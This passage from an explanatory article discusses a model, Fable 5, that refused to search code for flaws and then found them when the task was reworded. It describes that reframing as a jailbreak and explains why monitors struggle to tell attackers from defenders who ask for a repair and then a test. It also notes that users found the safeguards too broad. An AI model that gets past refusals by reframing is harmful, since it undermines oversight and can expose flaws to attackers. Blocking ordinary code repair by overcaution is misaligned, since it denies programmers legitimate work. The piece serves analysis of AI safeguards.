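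Both sides have a point, because they were answering different questions. Fable 5 refused to look for flaws and then found them when the task was described differently, which fits Wei and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic has the better argument about whether the result was dangerous, if it described the flaws accurately. But some caution is warranted, because the account of the demonstration comes from Anthropic and from someone who saw the report through Anthropic.

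The request presents monitors with a problem similar to that of a constraint stack, although it wasn't one. A model can't fix a flaw without finding it, so the permitted task includes a restricted one. Reading more of the conversation may not help, since an attacker and a defender could both ask for a repair and then for a test of it. They differ in whether they own the code and what they do with the answer. Asking them isn't enough, because attackers' logs often contain false claims of permission. Anthropic's separate access for trusted organisations relies on information from outside the conversation, but it doesn't help an independent programmer without that status.

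The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said it had worked with the government on a system that detects and blocks jailbreak attempts with high accuracy. The company had already acknowledged that many users found its safeguards too broad. Programmers often ask models to fix code, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt many of them.
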